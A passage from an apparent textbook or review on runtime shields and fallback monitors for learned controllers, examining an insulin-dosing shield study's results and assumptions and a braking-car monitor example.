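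### Runtime shields

One response to distribution shift is a runtime shield, a program that checks each action the model proposes while the machine is running and blocks or discourages those it predicts will be dangerous. Kwon and colleagues added one to all eight algorithms without retraining them.

Their shield takes the insulin doses to which the policy assigns the highest probability and forecasts the patient's glucose for each dose with every possible meal size. The forecasting program has learned several basic patterns of glucose change, and it can adapt to a new patient by finding the mixture that best fits their recent readings. The shield penalises any action whose forecast rises too high or drops below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, it recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin.

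The table gives the change in time in range for unseen patients, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 with insulin pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
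| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Kwon and colleagues emphasise gains of 13–14% for the strong baselines PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but these are for patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump. Averaged over all three types of treatment, the two algorithms gained 8.9 and 7.8 points. The shield did little for PCPO because it adjusts the policy's own preferences, which doesn't help much if most of them are bad. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose levels more variable with three of the algorithms.

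A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which could push glucose too low. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again. A designer therefore has to test the shield and the model together in a closed loop.

### What shields and fallbacks assume

Kwon and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. They prove that any action that passes their shield's 80 mg/dL check then keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for the length of the forecast, with the same probability. The shift to new patients still matters, because the designer now has to know how accurate the forecasts are for them instead of how well the policy treats them.

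The average forecast error was 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, well below 10, but an average doesn't show how often the largest error in a forecast exceeds 10. Kwon and colleagues trained and tested the forecasting program on data from the same simulator, and they warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make its forecasts wrong. If each forecast had a 1% chance of being bad and the errors were independent, there would be a 57% chance of at least one bad forecast in a week of 84 separate two-hour forecasts.

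The shield in the experiments is also weaker than the one in the theorem. It makes actions that fail the check less likely but doesn't rule them out. The forecast check is also off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where it tended to overreact, and this range includes the theorem's limit of 70. The time-in-range results are therefore better evidence for the shield than the theorem is.

A fallback needs enough time to work. On a road that allows 4 m/s², the braking car has to start braking 52 m from the obstacle, but with w = 0.9 it starts at 44.4 m. A monitor that measures the car's deceleration would detect the slippery road only after braking had started, too late to prevent the collision. A monitor that recognises the surface in advance would have to act at least 0.4 seconds before the model does.

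The monitor's error rate can shift too. Suppose a model fails in 15% of scenarios in a new town, a monitor catches 90% of those failures in time, and the fallback handles 95% of the failures caught. The overall failure rate would be about 2.2%, if false alarms do no harm. But if the designer measured the 90% in the old scenarios, it may not hold in the new town. Fog that causes errors in the camera network could also cause errors in a monitor that uses the same camera.

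Monitors are most useful when they depend on fewer assumptions than the model they check. A simple monitor for the braking car could measure speed v and distance with its own sensors and brake fully when the remaining distance fell to v²/10 + 2 metres. At 20 m/s it would act at 42 m, so it would never interfere with the w = 0.9 model in normal use. At 25 m/s it would act at 64.5 m and stop the car in time on a wet road, even though the designer had left speed out of the environment model. On the road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would act too late, because the 10 in its formula comes from assuming that the car can always brake at 5 m/s² or more.
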